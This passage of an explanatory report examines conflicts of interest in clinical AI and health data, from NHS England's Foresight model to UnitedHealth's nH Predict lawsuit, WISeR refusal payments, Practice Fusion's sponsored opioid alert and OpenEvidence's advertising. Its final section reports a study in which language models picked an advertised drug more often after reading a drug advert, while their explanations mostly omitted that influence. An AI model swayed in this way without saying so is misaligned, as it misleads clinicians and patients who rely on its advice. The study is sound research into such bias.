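Foresight's builders at UCL and King's College London used a much larger set of records and kept it inside the NHS. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* compares the model to autocomplete. It treats a patient's history as a sequence of events, such as a diabetes diagnosis, a prescription and a hospital admission, and learns to predict the next one. The researchers trained it on more than 10 billion events of over 40,000 types, recorded between November 2018 and December 2023. *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* (Ball, 2025) reports that they adapted Llama 2, an open model from Meta.

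Foresight was trained in NHS England's Secure Data Environment, where approved researchers can analyse records but can't take them away. The trained model also had to stay there. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied the computing and, according to NHS England, never had access to the data or the model. This was much stricter than the Royal Free's arrangement, which gave DeepMind identifiable records.

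A national dataset is medically useful because it includes enough people from minority groups and with rare diseases for a model to learn about them. King's College London says that an earlier version of Foresight, tested at two NHS trusts, showed potential for forecasting patients' disorders, symptoms and medications. But Foresight wasn't clinician-led in the sense used here. University researchers chose its purpose, and the organisations representing the family doctors (GPs) who had supplied many of the records didn't know about it.

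### The doctors' objection

GP practices in England, which are data controllers for their patients' records, agreed early in the pandemic to supply coded medical histories to the NHS for work on COVID-19. In May 2025 a joint IT committee of the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners wrote to NHS England that it was "very surprised and extremely concerned" to learn of Foresight, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns*. The committee wanted NHS England to pause the work and refer itself to the ICO. The college's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, said doctors wanted to be sure that the data was not being used beyond its agreed scope (RCGP, 2025). NHS England paused the project (Pulse, *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*).

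Whether Foresight stayed within that scope depends on what counts as COVID-19 research. The infection can damage the heart and other organs, and the pandemic delayed treatment for many other illnesses, so a model of people's wider health could help researchers study the effects of both. Digital Health's *Researchers pilot AI model to predict future health outcomes* reported before the dispute that the pilot was restricted to COVID-19 research. But a model that learns 40,000 types of event can be used for far more than COVID-19 research, and the researchers hoped to expand its uses. The original promise to GPs would mean little if a project could satisfy it by including COVID-19 among thousands of other topics.

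There is also a case for relaxing the promise. Cathie Sudlow, who led the government-commissioned review *Uniting the UK's Health Data* (2024), told a parliamentary committee that similar access could help research on heart disease, cancer and dementia. The campaign group medConfidential replies, in *The Adolescent Health Study*, that these are long-term problems and don't justify emergency rules. Its objection is strongest for data the NHS has already collected under a narrower promise. For future data, the government could argue openly for wider use and let patients opt out.

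### Who approved the project

Health Data Research UK, a research charity, arranged the researchers' access through its British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre. NHS England describes the approval process as rigorous and says members of the public took part. medConfidential, however, alleges in its July 2025 complaint, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations*, that the charity's own board approved the project and that neither NHS England's Advisory Group for Data nor a separate panel with GP representatives reviewed it.

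The health minister Gillian Merron told Parliament in *Medical Records* (2025) that the underlying agreement dated from before the advisory group existed and covered a whole programme of research on COVID-19 and heart disease. This explains how Foresight could begin without the group's review, but an agreement from 2020 is weak evidence that anyone had considered the risks of a large AI model.

The choice of reviewer seems to have mattered. According to medConfidential, NHS England sent the charity's other pending projects to the advisory group in June 2025, and the group declined to support most of them, although the charity had already approved them. The group may have applied stricter standards than a board set up during an emergency. Even so, GPs and patients who had relied on NHS England's usual review had reason to feel misled.

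Public researchers have secondary interests too. A successful national model could bring its builders publications, grants and promotion, and ministers could present it as a triumph for the NHS. medConfidential also quotes a contributor statement that credits one researcher with coordinating approvals and access. If that role included judging the project, the researcher had a conflict of interest even without a prospect of financial gain. The advisory group had a smaller conflict to manage. According to its June minutes (NHS England, 2025), one member declared a professional link to King's College London, and the group let her take part. Her declaration at least allowed outsiders to consider whether the link mattered.

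### The pause and the missing results

NHS England has released little about its inquiry. It gave the advisory group a spoken update in a confidential session in August 2025 (NHS England, 2025). The next month, the ICO withheld part of its own correspondence about Foresight from someone who had requested it (ICO, 2025). medConfidential says the ICO found that NHS England, rather than the charity, was the data controller, and accepted NHS England's position that Foresight was a COVID-19 project. medConfidential disputes both conclusions, so its account is not a neutral source for the ICO's reasoning.

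In August 2026 the researchers posted a paper on the model. In the passages that medConfidential quotes, they say they had trained several versions, including one on the full training set, and had measured how well these predicted outcomes related to COVID-19. But NHS England paused their access before they had asked to export the results, so outsiders have no performance figures from the national model.

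The pause explains why the researchers couldn't release results afterwards, but not why the publicity came before any checked results had left the secure environment. The May 2025 announcement suggested that the model could help doctors intervene earlier and save lives, and NHS England's page still refers to "significant potential benefits". These claims resemble a vendor's advertising, although no company was selling the model. In *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), medConfidential says the team still hasn't submitted Foresight for approval, and the project remains paused.

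| | Streams | Foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The Royal Free and DeepMind | NHS England, the research charity and university researchers |
| Who could refuse | Patients had too little information to object | Patients with a GP opt-out, but the national opt-out didn't apply |
| Who stood to gain | The trust, its patients and DeepMind | Patients, researchers, the NHS and its technology suppliers |
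| Evidence of benefit | Faster recognition, no clear effect on recovery | No released results |

### Consent, opt-outs and other controls

Asking each patient for explicit consent gives patients the clearest control, but it is slow for a national dataset, and the people who reply may differ from those who don't. It works better for studies that recruit volunteers, such as UK Biobank. Even then, using the data can conflict with a promise made to someone other than the volunteers. In 2026 the health secretary decided to let UK Biobank have GP records that the NHS had collected only for the pandemic. medConfidential criticises this decision in *Why the Biobank breaches matter to you*. The volunteers had agreed to take part in research, but the GPs who supplied the records had no choice about the new use.

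Patients in England can ask their GP practice not to share their records for purposes beyond their care, and can also register a national opt-out. medConfidential says the GP dataset left out patients who had objected through their practice, but NHS England didn't apply the national opt-out because of an exception for the pandemic. The records of a patient who had registered only the national opt-out could therefore be in Foresight's training data. Opting out now wouldn't remove what the model has already learned from that patient's records, and retraining it without them would be expensive.

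Opt-outs can also make a model worse for the people who opt out. Suppose 2% of the population has a stigmatised illness, and half of those people opt out, compared with 5% of everyone else. The illness will appear in only about 1.1% of the remaining records. A model trained on those records could underestimate how common the illness is, so a health service has a practical as well as an ethical reason to keep patients' trust.

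Data access committees can refuse projects that individual patients never hear about. NHS England's advisory group includes independent specialists in ethics and data governance and a lay adviser, alongside the organisation's own staff (NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)*, 2025). But NHS England makes the decisions, and the group can advise only on projects that are sent to it.

A secure research environment limits copying and lets the NHS check results before they leave. It does less to hide patients' identities from the researchers using it. NHS England replaces names, addresses, birth dates and NHS numbers with a code, but medConfidential points out that the dates a woman gave birth to three children would probably identify her to somebody who knew them. Under ICO guidance, coded records of this kind are personal data. The GPs' main complaint about Foresight was over whether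 researchers should be using the records for a particular purpose, which a secure environment cannot resolve.

Public deliberation could help with that question if it happens before the decision. Members of the public helped to review Foresight, but only within the charity's own process. A broader NHS engagement programme has a steering group chaired by the National Data Guardian, with lay members, doctors' organisations, the drug industry's trade body and medConfidential itself, according to NHS England's *Steering group minutes August 2025* (2025). This range makes it harder for one interest to choose all the questions, although the government can still ignore the programme's findings.

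The NHS could also ask for a share of the returns, through fees, cheaper software or equity in a company. This would address the complaint that companies profit from records that the public paid to create. But it would give the NHS a reason to approve more sharing, much as Memorial Sloan Kettering's stake in Paige gave the hospital an interest in the company's success. It would also give no control to patients who object to their records being used, whoever profits.

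### What patients accept

People's views depend on what the data is used for as well as who holds it. *The One-Way Mirror*, a 2016 study by Ipsos MORI for the Wellcome Trust, found that more people in Britain supported than opposed letting companies use health data for research. Participants wanted a clear public benefit and objected most to uses in insurance and marketing. The study preceded most of the publicity about DeepMind, so it can't show how people feel about AI companies now.

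In September 2026 the health innovation minister, James Frith, told MPs that mistrust of Palantir, an American data company that supplies software to the NHS, was driving people to opt out of data sharing. Stanciuc (2026) reported about 60,000 more opt-outs in four months, or roughly one person in a thousand in England. Palantir may not be the only cause, because in May the BMA had publicly reminded patients of their right to opt out, during a dispute over plans for a single national patient record (BMA, 2026).

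These numbers don't measure how many people object to companies using their records, because many who dislike the sharing won't know how to opt out. They are also a poor guide to attitudes towards publicly led projects like Foresight, where the recorded objections came mainly from doctors and campaigners. The BMA and medConfidential want the NHS App to show patients how their records are used, which would let people object to a particular use instead of withdrawing from research altogether.

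GPs may soon have less power to object on their patients' behalf. In *Data sovereignty and stewardship* (2026), Sana Ali, a trainee GP, warns that the government's proposals would move control over patient records from clinicians to politicians. If these proposals had been law in 2025, NHS England might have had less reason to pause Foresight when the doctors complained.

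## Insurers' models: predicted cost and refused care

DeepMind and the Foresight researchers used NHS records to detect or predict illness, while health insurers in the United States also use patients' records to predict what care will cost and to decide whether to pay for it. An insurer has good reason not to pay for useless treatment, but it also saves money when a patient goes without useful treatment. This interest can influence a model if the model is trained to predict spending instead of illness, or if a company earns more by refusing more requests.

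### A risk score that predicted cost

Many US hospitals and insurers give their sickest patients extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are limited, so they often use commercial software to choose patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used product. They compared the health of patients with the same risk score, using the records of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital.

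The hospital automatically considered patients for extra help if their scores were in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients averaged 3.8. The software didn't use race as an input. The bias came from what it was trained to predict, the patient's total medical spending. Black patients had less access to care and cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of illnesses.

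Suppose two patients, one white and one Black, each have four chronic illnesses. The white patient sees specialists regularly, while the Black patient has trouble getting appointments. The programme accepts anyone with a predicted cost of at least $12,000.

| Patient | Chronic illnesses | Yearly cost per illness | Predicted cost | Illnesses needed to qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White patient | 4 | $3,000 | $12,000 | 4 |
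| Black patient | 4 | $2,000 | $8,000 | 6 |

Even if both cost predictions are accurate, the Black patient must develop two more illnesses to get the same help. A model trained to predict the number of illnesses would give both patients the same score. In the real data, the software predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so its maker could have checked its accuracy by race and found nothing wrong. Like the billing codes in Epic's first sepsis model, the label recorded what the health system had done for patients, which is a poor measure of how ill they were.

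Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The exact figure depends on measuring need by the number of chronic illnesses, which ignores their severity.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own data from about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Together they tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced Black patients' excess of chronic illnesses at any given score by 84%. The company could therefore remove most of the bias without discarding its product or collecting new data. The study doesn't name the manufacturer, but The Washington Post identified it as Optum, part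 of UnitedHealth Group, which also owns the largest US health insurer.

A model that predicts cost suits an insurer because the most expensive patients offer the largest savings. But this doesn't prove that the manufacturer chose to predict cost for that reason. Every insurance claim already records a cost, whereas health takes more work to measure, and non-profit and government groups had built similar models. A hospital whose contract rewards lower spending has the same reason as an insurer to accept a model that predicts cost.

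### How UnitedHealth uses nH Predict

Medicare is the US government's health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over. About half the people it covers are in Medicare Advantage, where the government pays private insurers a set amount per member to provide benefits. Within limits, the insurers keep what they don't spend on care.

After a stroke or a broken hip, a patient may move from hospital to a skilled nursing facility for rehabilitation. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, reviews these stays for UnitedHealth's insurance plans and uses a model called nH Predict. The model compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients, according to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) in a lawsuit against the company.

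UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) lists what the model estimates:

- how much function the patient may regain
- how long the patient will stay in the facility
- how much therapy the patient will receive
- how likely the patient is to return to hospital
- how much help the patient will need from carers afterwards
- where similar patients went when they left

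Length of stay is a risky label for deciding how much care someone needs. A past stay may have ended because the patient recovered or because an insurer stopped paying. If a model learns from many stays that ended because payment stopped, it will predict early departures for similar patients, and an insurer could mistake its own past refusals for evidence of quick recovery.

### What the lawsuit alleges

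Patients and the families of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. One of the patients was Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle. The insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for almost a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026). Potter is a former insurance executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices.

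The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgment to end payment for care. It also alleges that managers told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length and disciplined or dismissed those who didn't. The claims about staff targets come from reporting by STAT, which obtained internal documents. No court has ruled on these claims. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours, which would leave almost no room for clinical judgment if the target applied to each patient. It would leave more room if the target applied to the average over many patients.

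UnitedHealth denies using nH Predict to refuse care. It says that about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed staff, can approve care but can't refuse it, and that they refer doubtful cases to about 122 doctors. It says these doctors apply Medicare's rules to each patient without relying on nH Predict. According to the company, the model's forecast helps families and facilities prepare for a patient's return home, for instance by ordering safety equipment. The company also says that in May 2023 coordinators stopped using the model when reviewing requests for admission.

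Even if doctors make every refusal, the model could still affect how many there are. UnitedHealth says coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient still qualifies. If a patient needs 25 days of care but the model predicts 16, the review may come on day 16. The doctor may still decide correctly, but a wrong refusal then would end payment nine days too early.

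### Why overturned appeals don't give an error rate

The "90% error rate" that news reports and social media posts often attribute to nH Predict comes from the complaint, which alleges that over 90% of refusals are reversed on appeal. The plaintiffs make this claim "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something they believe but can't yet prove. Even if the figure is correct, it covers only the refusals that patients appealed, and those patients probably had the strongest cases.

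The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, but that figure comes from a study of a different kind of insurance, the plans sold to individuals under the Affordable Care Act. According to Potter, insurers across Medicare Advantage refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients or doctors appealed about 12% of these refusals, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded.

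That means about 380,000 refusals were appealed and at least 307,000, or roughly 10% of all refusals, were reversed. Nobody appealed the other 2.8 million. If every reversed refusal was wrong, the overall share of wrong refusals was between about 10%, if all the unappealed ones were correct, and about 98%, if none were. The true share could be below 10%, because some appeals succeed when a doctor supplies a missing document, and the original decision may have been reasonable without it.

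These figures cover every insurer and every kind of request, so they can't give an error rate for nH Predict. They also measure insurers' final decisions, not nH Predict's forecasts. To test the forecasts, independent clinicians would need to judge how long a random sample of patients needed care, without seeing the model's predictions. The sample would have to include patients whose care the insurer approved, since a forecast can be too long as well as too short. The high rate of successful appeals is still concerning because it suggests that many patients who didn't appeal would have won.

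### Where the lawsuit stands

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents told members that clinical staff and physicians would make decisions about their care, and the remaining question is whether the company did as it said. The judge did not rule on whether the allegations are true.

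In March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over many of the documents it had tried to withhold. According to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, these include the coordinators' and doctors' performance reviews and pay records, and records on the savings expected from buying naviHealth. The pay records could be the most useful evidence on conflicts of interest, because they may show whether staff earned more by keeping stays short.

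UnitedHealth later asked to add another defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which bars customers from recovering money by claiming that a regulator-approved price was too high. The plaintiffs objected that the request came more than a year after the deadline (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed the defence on 1 September and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). As of 18 September, the date of the latest filing listed by Georgetown Law, the court had not ruled on whether UnitedHealth used the model to refuse care or whether the case could proceed for all affected members. Humana, another insurer that used naviHealth, faces a similar suit.

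### How WISeR pays for refusals

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, rarely required doctors to get approval before treating a patient. That changed in six states on 1 January 2026 with the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR. The programme covers 41 types of service, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. Technology companies review the requests for approval, and the government encourages them to use AI.

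A company earns money only when it refuses a request or a claim. The federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which run Medicare, set out the formula in CMS's *WISeR Model Participant Guide*:

payment = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The benchmark is Medicare's average recent spending when patients in that state receive the service. The discount is the share of claims for the service that Medicare's existing contractors refused as medically unnecessary in 2025, so companies don't earn money for savings Medicare was already making. The quality multiplier is 100% for companies that earn at least 85% of the available quality points, 95% for those that earn 60% to 84%, and 90% for the rest.

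Suppose the benchmark is $1,000 and the discount is 4%. If the company refuses a request, it earns $240 ($1,000 × 0.96 × 0.25) with a good quality score and $216 with the worst. If it approves the request, it earns nothing but still pays for the review. Doctors can treat a patient without requesting approval first, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it, and earns a similar share if it refuses the claim.

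CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes several safeguards. A licensed clinician must review every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and discuss it with a clinician who has relevant expertise. The company should normally decide within three days, or two in urgent cases. It gets at most one payment per patient for the same service, however often the doctor resubmits, and loses that payment if a resubmission within 120 days or a later appeal succeeds. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payment or remove a company from the programme.

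These rules reduce the incentive to refuse appropriate care but don't remove it. If a company wrongly refuses 100 requests worth $240 each and doctors get 70 of the refusals overturned, the company keeps $7,200 for the other 30. It would earn nothing by approving all 100. CMS argues that the cost of repeat reviews encourages companies to decide correctly the first time, but in this example each repeat review would have to cost the company more than about $100 to make the wrong refusals unprofitable. The threat of audits and removal is a greater deterrent, but its strength depends on how many wrong refusals CMS detects.

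The clinician who must confirm each refusal works for the company that earns money from it. A simpler safeguard would be to pay the same fee for every review, whatever the decision. Medicare already pays its regional contractors for the cost of their reviews, according to Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

Doctors who show that they follow Medicare's rules can avoid the reviews. From July 2026, companies had to start exempting those who had submitted at least ten requests and had at least 90% approved. This spares reliable doctors the paperwork, but the company decides which requests count towards the 90% and earns nothing from a doctor once the exemption begins. CMS therefore needs to check the refusals given to doctors who fall just short.

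### The first months of WISeR

Use of the targeted services fell quickly in the six pilot states. Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University compared these states with the rest of the country, using records from January 2024 to June 2026. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports that patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer steroid injections for back pain than expected from trends elsewhere, and that use of the other targeted services was nearly 20% lower.

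The researchers found no significant change in services that WISeR didn't cover, which makes it more likely that the programme caused the fall. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, points out that the records included patients who weren't on Medicare. WISeR doesn't apply to those patients, so the fall among Medicare patients may have been larger. Neprash says the study can't yet show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

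Delays may explain some of the early fall, which was largest in the first three months, when several of the companies were struggling to issue decisions. Hanson describes warning letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. In New Jersey, Genzeon had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some of them 23 days old. Zyter hadn't sent any decision letters in Arizona, and Innovaccer's website for requests in Ohio didn't open by its extended deadline. CMS also told Virtix Health, in Washington State, that its "denial patterns" raised questions about whether it was following the programme's guidance.

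Genzeon accepted responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a rushed start and said the problems hadn't affected its clinical reviews. The letters show that CMS was supervising the companies, but they don't show how many patients missed care they needed.

The letters became public because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued CMS for records. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026), written for the group, says an earlier release of about 1,000 pages shows widespread delays and refusals and includes reports of harm to patients. *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) highlights 5,944 refusals and a wait of 83 days. These figures don't show how many refusals were wrong or whether the wait was typical.

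A survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State gives a better idea of typical delays. Procedures that hospitals had once completed in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approval. The state's hospital association ran the survey, and its members lose income when procedures don't go ahead, so it has an interest in the result too.

In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress for review before it took effect. In June a House committee approved a bill to block WISeR's funding, but the bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 along party lines against taking up a repeal (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). WISeR is due to run until the end of 2031, but the temporary law funding the government expires on 11 December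 2026, and Congress could use the next spending bill to stop the programme.

### The case for reviewing care

InsuranceNewsNet's *CMS launches WISeR Model for Medicare prior authorization* cites an estimate by Congress's Medicare advisers that Medicare spent up to $5.8 billion in 2022 on services that do little good. Unnecessary procedures can also hurt patients. An injection can cause an infection, for example, and an implanted device may need further surgery.

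Spending varies more between states than illness is likely to explain. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* found that yearly spending on skin substitutes was $143 per person in Ohio and $674 in Oklahoma, because of differences in both use and price. Doctors and clinics also have a conflict of interest, since they earn money from each treatment they provide. A reviewer with no stake in the decision could protect patients from this conflict.

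Some evidence suggests that reviews can save money safely. When Medicare began to require advance approval for repeated non-emergency ambulance journeys, spending fell without harm to quality of care or access, according to CMS's Federal Register notice announcing WISeR (2025). But Medicare's regional contractors carried out those reviews and didn't earn a share of the savings, so the result supports advance approval more than it supports WISeR's way of paying for it.

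UnitedHealth similarly defends its reviews by arguing that Congress created Medicare Advantage partly so that private plans could control costs. That goal justifies checking whether a patient still needs a nursing facility, but the insurer should be able to show that its checks are accurate.

### Laws that require a clinician's decision

Several states now limit insurers' use of AI to refuse care. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows only a physician or another qualified clinician to refuse, delay or reduce care on medical grounds. It also bars insurers' AI tools from basing decisions solely on data about groups of patients. A Texas law passed in 2025 forbids the use of automated systems to make such refusals, even in part. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each refusal individually.

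These laws do little for the patients in the UnitedHealth case or in WISeR, even though Texas and Arizona are both WISeR states. Federal law overrides most state rules on Medicare Advantage, and traditional Medicare is a federal programme. Medicare's own rules require private plans to have a physician or another suitable professional review refusals made on medical grounds. In 2024, CMS told insurers that an algorithm can assist with a coverage decision but that the decision must reflect the patient's circumstances.

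A clinician's involvement may make little difference if the review is very quick. Potter describes a lawsuit alleging that doctors at another insurer, Cigna, used a system called PxDx to refuse claims in batches, at about one a second. If that is true, the doctors can't have read the patients' records, and a law that only required a doctor to make each refusal would have changed little. Regulators would also need to check how long reviewers spend on each case and whether their pay depends on the outcome.

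## Drug-company money in clinical decision support: Practice Fusion and OpenEvidence

Drug companies earn more when doctors prescribe more of their products. Clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians alerts, scores or advice about a particular patient or question, lets those companies reach doctors when doctors are choosing a treatment. Practice Fusion, a US maker of EHR software, took money from an opioid company to build an alert meant to increase opioid prescriptions. OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers doctors' medical questions, sells advertising to drug companies but promises that advertisers can't influence its answers.

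### The alert an opioid company paid for

Practice Fusion's alerts followed written rules and didn't use a trained model. A rule-based alert appears whenever a patient's record meets certain conditions, such as a particular diagnosis together with a pain score above 4. The alert then suggests a test or a treatment.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* (2020), Practice Fusion asked a major opioid company for nearly $1 million to create an alert about pain. The opioid company's marketing department provided the money and helped design the alert. Both companies believed the alert would influence doctors' prescriptions of extended-release opioids, which release the drug slowly over many hours. Practice Fusion promoted the deal to the opioid company as a good investment because doctors would prescribe more.

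The department also alleged that drug companies helped choose the medical guidelines behind the alerts they sponsored, set the criteria for when an alert would appear, and in some cases wrote the text. Some of the alerts didn't reflect accepted medical standards.

A sponsor who controls the criteria for when an alert appears can change treatment without making a false statement. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients in pain, and a guideline supports considering a long-acting opioid for 50 who have severe pain that other treatments haven't relieved. An alert limited to those 50 might help them. If the sponsor drops the condition about other treatments and lowers the required pain score, the same text might appear for 400 patients. A doctor who sees one patient at a time would be unlikely to notice.

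### What Practice Fusion admitted

Practice Fusion admitted only some of the government's allegations. In the criminal case, it signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file charges but postpone pursuing them while the company meets certain conditions. The civil settlements resolved the government's other claims without a finding of liability.

| | Admitted in the criminal case | Alleged in the civil case |
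|---|---|---|
| Sponsored alerts | The pain alert | The pain alert and 13 others |
| Conduct | Asked for and took kickbacks to influence opioid prescriptions | Took kickbacks from several drug companies and let them help design alerts |
| Other claims | None | Misled the body that certified its software |
| Payment | Over $26 million | About $118.6 million |

The $145 million total is a poor measure of what the sponsored alerts cost the company, because part of it settled the claim that Practice Fusion had hidden faults in its software, including its inability to export patients' records in a standard format. The government said this had led doctors to claim federal payments they weren't entitled to.

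The harm to patients is also unclear. Doctors wrote "numerous prescriptions" between 2014 and 2019 after seeing sponsored alerts, but they would have written some of them anyway, and the Justice Department didn't estimate how many the alerts caused. The criminal charges concerned the kickbacks themselves.

The agreement allowed Practice Fusion to use sponsored alerts only if an independent organisation approved each one first. It also required the company to publish documents about its conduct. The approval process can catch a distorted guideline or a threshold set too low, but it can't correct the choice of subject, because a drug company will pay for an accurate alert about its own product and nobody has the same reason to pay for one about a cheap generic drug.

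Hospitals and doctors can introduce similar biases into alerts they design themselves. *Stakeholder bias in best practice advisories*, an ethics paper about pop-up alerts in record systems, warns that these alerts may encourage overuse of services or devices without the recipient knowing. A hospital that earns money from scans could write an alert that suggests one in every doubtful case. There would be no kickback to prosecute, because no outside company would have paid for the alert.

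### How OpenEvidence answers questions

The entrepreneur Daniel Nadler founded OpenEvidence in 2022. A doctor types a question in ordinary language, with any relevant patient details, and the software searches the medical literature and writes an answer with references. Nadler calls it a search engine that always provides its sources, according to *OpenEvidence*, a review by a librarian and a library assistant at the University of Toronto (Martyniuk and McNeil, 2026). The software's sources include articles from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*. The service is industry-driven because the company decides its purpose, its sources and how it makes money.

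OpenEvidence told NBC News that about 65% of US doctors used its tool in April 2026, across almost 27 million clinical encounters (quoted in beSpacific's *Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool*). A *JAMA* study published that October lends these figures some support. It covered 271 million questions and counted more than 703,000 monthly active users by the end of the study period in June 2026, according to *OpenEvidence* (2026), an article on the Swiss medical site iamedicale. That number may include clinicians who aren't doctors, and three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence.

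OpenEvidence is free for doctors and makes most of its money from advertising. Drug and device companies buy short video ads that are matched to what a doctor is searching for, according to eWeek's *‘ChatGPT for Doctors’ Startup OpenEvidence Secures $12B Valuation*. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that annualised revenue (one month's income multiplied by 12) grew from $7.9 million at the end of 2024 to $150 million a year later and $300 million in July 2026.

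*AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA* (Stenlund, 2026), a Swedish article that draws on the Financial Times, gives a higher figure of $400 million to $500 million in expected advertising revenue for 2026. That is hard to reconcile with Sacra's estimates, on which the company would have earned roughly $130 million by the end of July if growth was steady. Monthly income would then have to more than double to reach $400 million for the year. On either figure, advertising has become a large business in under two years. Investors valued the company at $15 billion in September.

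### How OpenEvidence differs from Practice Fusion

The opioid company paid Practice Fusion to shape its medical advice and helped design an alert that was meant to look like neutral guidance. Practice Fusion admitted to a crime. OpenEvidence's advertisers pay for space on the screen, and OpenEvidence promises to mark advertisements clearly and keep them separate from its answers. Press reports on its advertising include no case in which an advertiser changed an answer.

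In its advertising policy, OpenEvidence (2024) calls the software that writes answers and the software that displays advertisements "fully unconnected systems" and says that advertisers "cannot and will never be able to" influence the answers. If this is accurate, the answers come from the medical literature whether or not a drug's maker has bought advertising.

"Fully unconnected" can't be literally true if advertisements depend on what doctors search for, because the advertising software must receive some information about the question. The answers would still be protected if nothing from the advertising side could influence them, but outsiders can't confirm that by reading a policy. OpenEvidence can also change the policy at any time, and the version quoted here dates from August 2024, when advertisers paid the company a small fraction of what they pay now.

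The policy also permits links to sponsored areas of the platform and "native advertisements", which resemble the content around them. Clear labels matter more for these than for a video, because readers could more easily mistake them for an answer. OpenEvidence says it vets its advertisers closely, but it makes them responsible for the accuracy of their advertisements.

Even if a company runs its advertising and its answers on separate software, the managers who want to please advertisers can also decide how the service presents its answers, for example whether it compares prices or puts generic drugs first. They have a strong reason not to favor advertisers, since doctors could switch to a competitor if they learned that someone had paid for the advice. However, this protects patients only if doctors would notice a biased answer. Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free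 AI Chatbot, Report Says* relays NBC's finding that most of the doctors NBC interviewed open the cited sources only when a result surprises them.

### An experiment with drug advertisements

A biased answer may not look surprising. Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York tested how a language model answers a medical question after reading a drug advertisement. They published the study, *Ad-verse Effects*, in *The Lancet Digital Health* on 11 November 2026. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes its design and main results.

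The researchers tested 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 33 clinical cases written by physicians. In the main experiment, each model chose one of four drugs for the patient. Sometimes the model saw only the case, and sometimes it saw a real advertisement for one of the drugs immediately before the case. The advertisement was labelled as paid for, and it described the drug without asking the model to recommend it. Since the patient and the four choices stayed the same, the researchers could attribute a consistent change in the answers to the advertisement. They analysed 258,559 responses in all.

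The models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the advertisement and 47.6% with it, an increase of about one response in every eight.

The effect of advertisements varied widely between companies' models. *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), also on iamedicale, reports that the advertised drug's share rose by more than 20 percentage points for all three of Google's Gemini models and by 3 to 18 points for OpenAI's models. It found no clear effect on Anthropic's three most advanced Claude models. In four combinations of model and drug, advertisements raised the drug's share from 0% to 100%. Two of these involved dapagliflozin for heart failure. The researchers tested versions from February 2026, so newer models may respond differently, but the results show that a model can read an advertisement without being swayed by it.

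The models' free-text explanations of their choices mentioned the advertisement in only 29.9% of responses, ranging from 5% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. Responses that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's arguments, compared with 19.4% for other responses. Some of that gap is to be expected, because a recommendation for a drug will list its advantages, as the advertisement does. The models' stated confidence didn't change, so readers couldn't have used it to detect the advertisement's influence.

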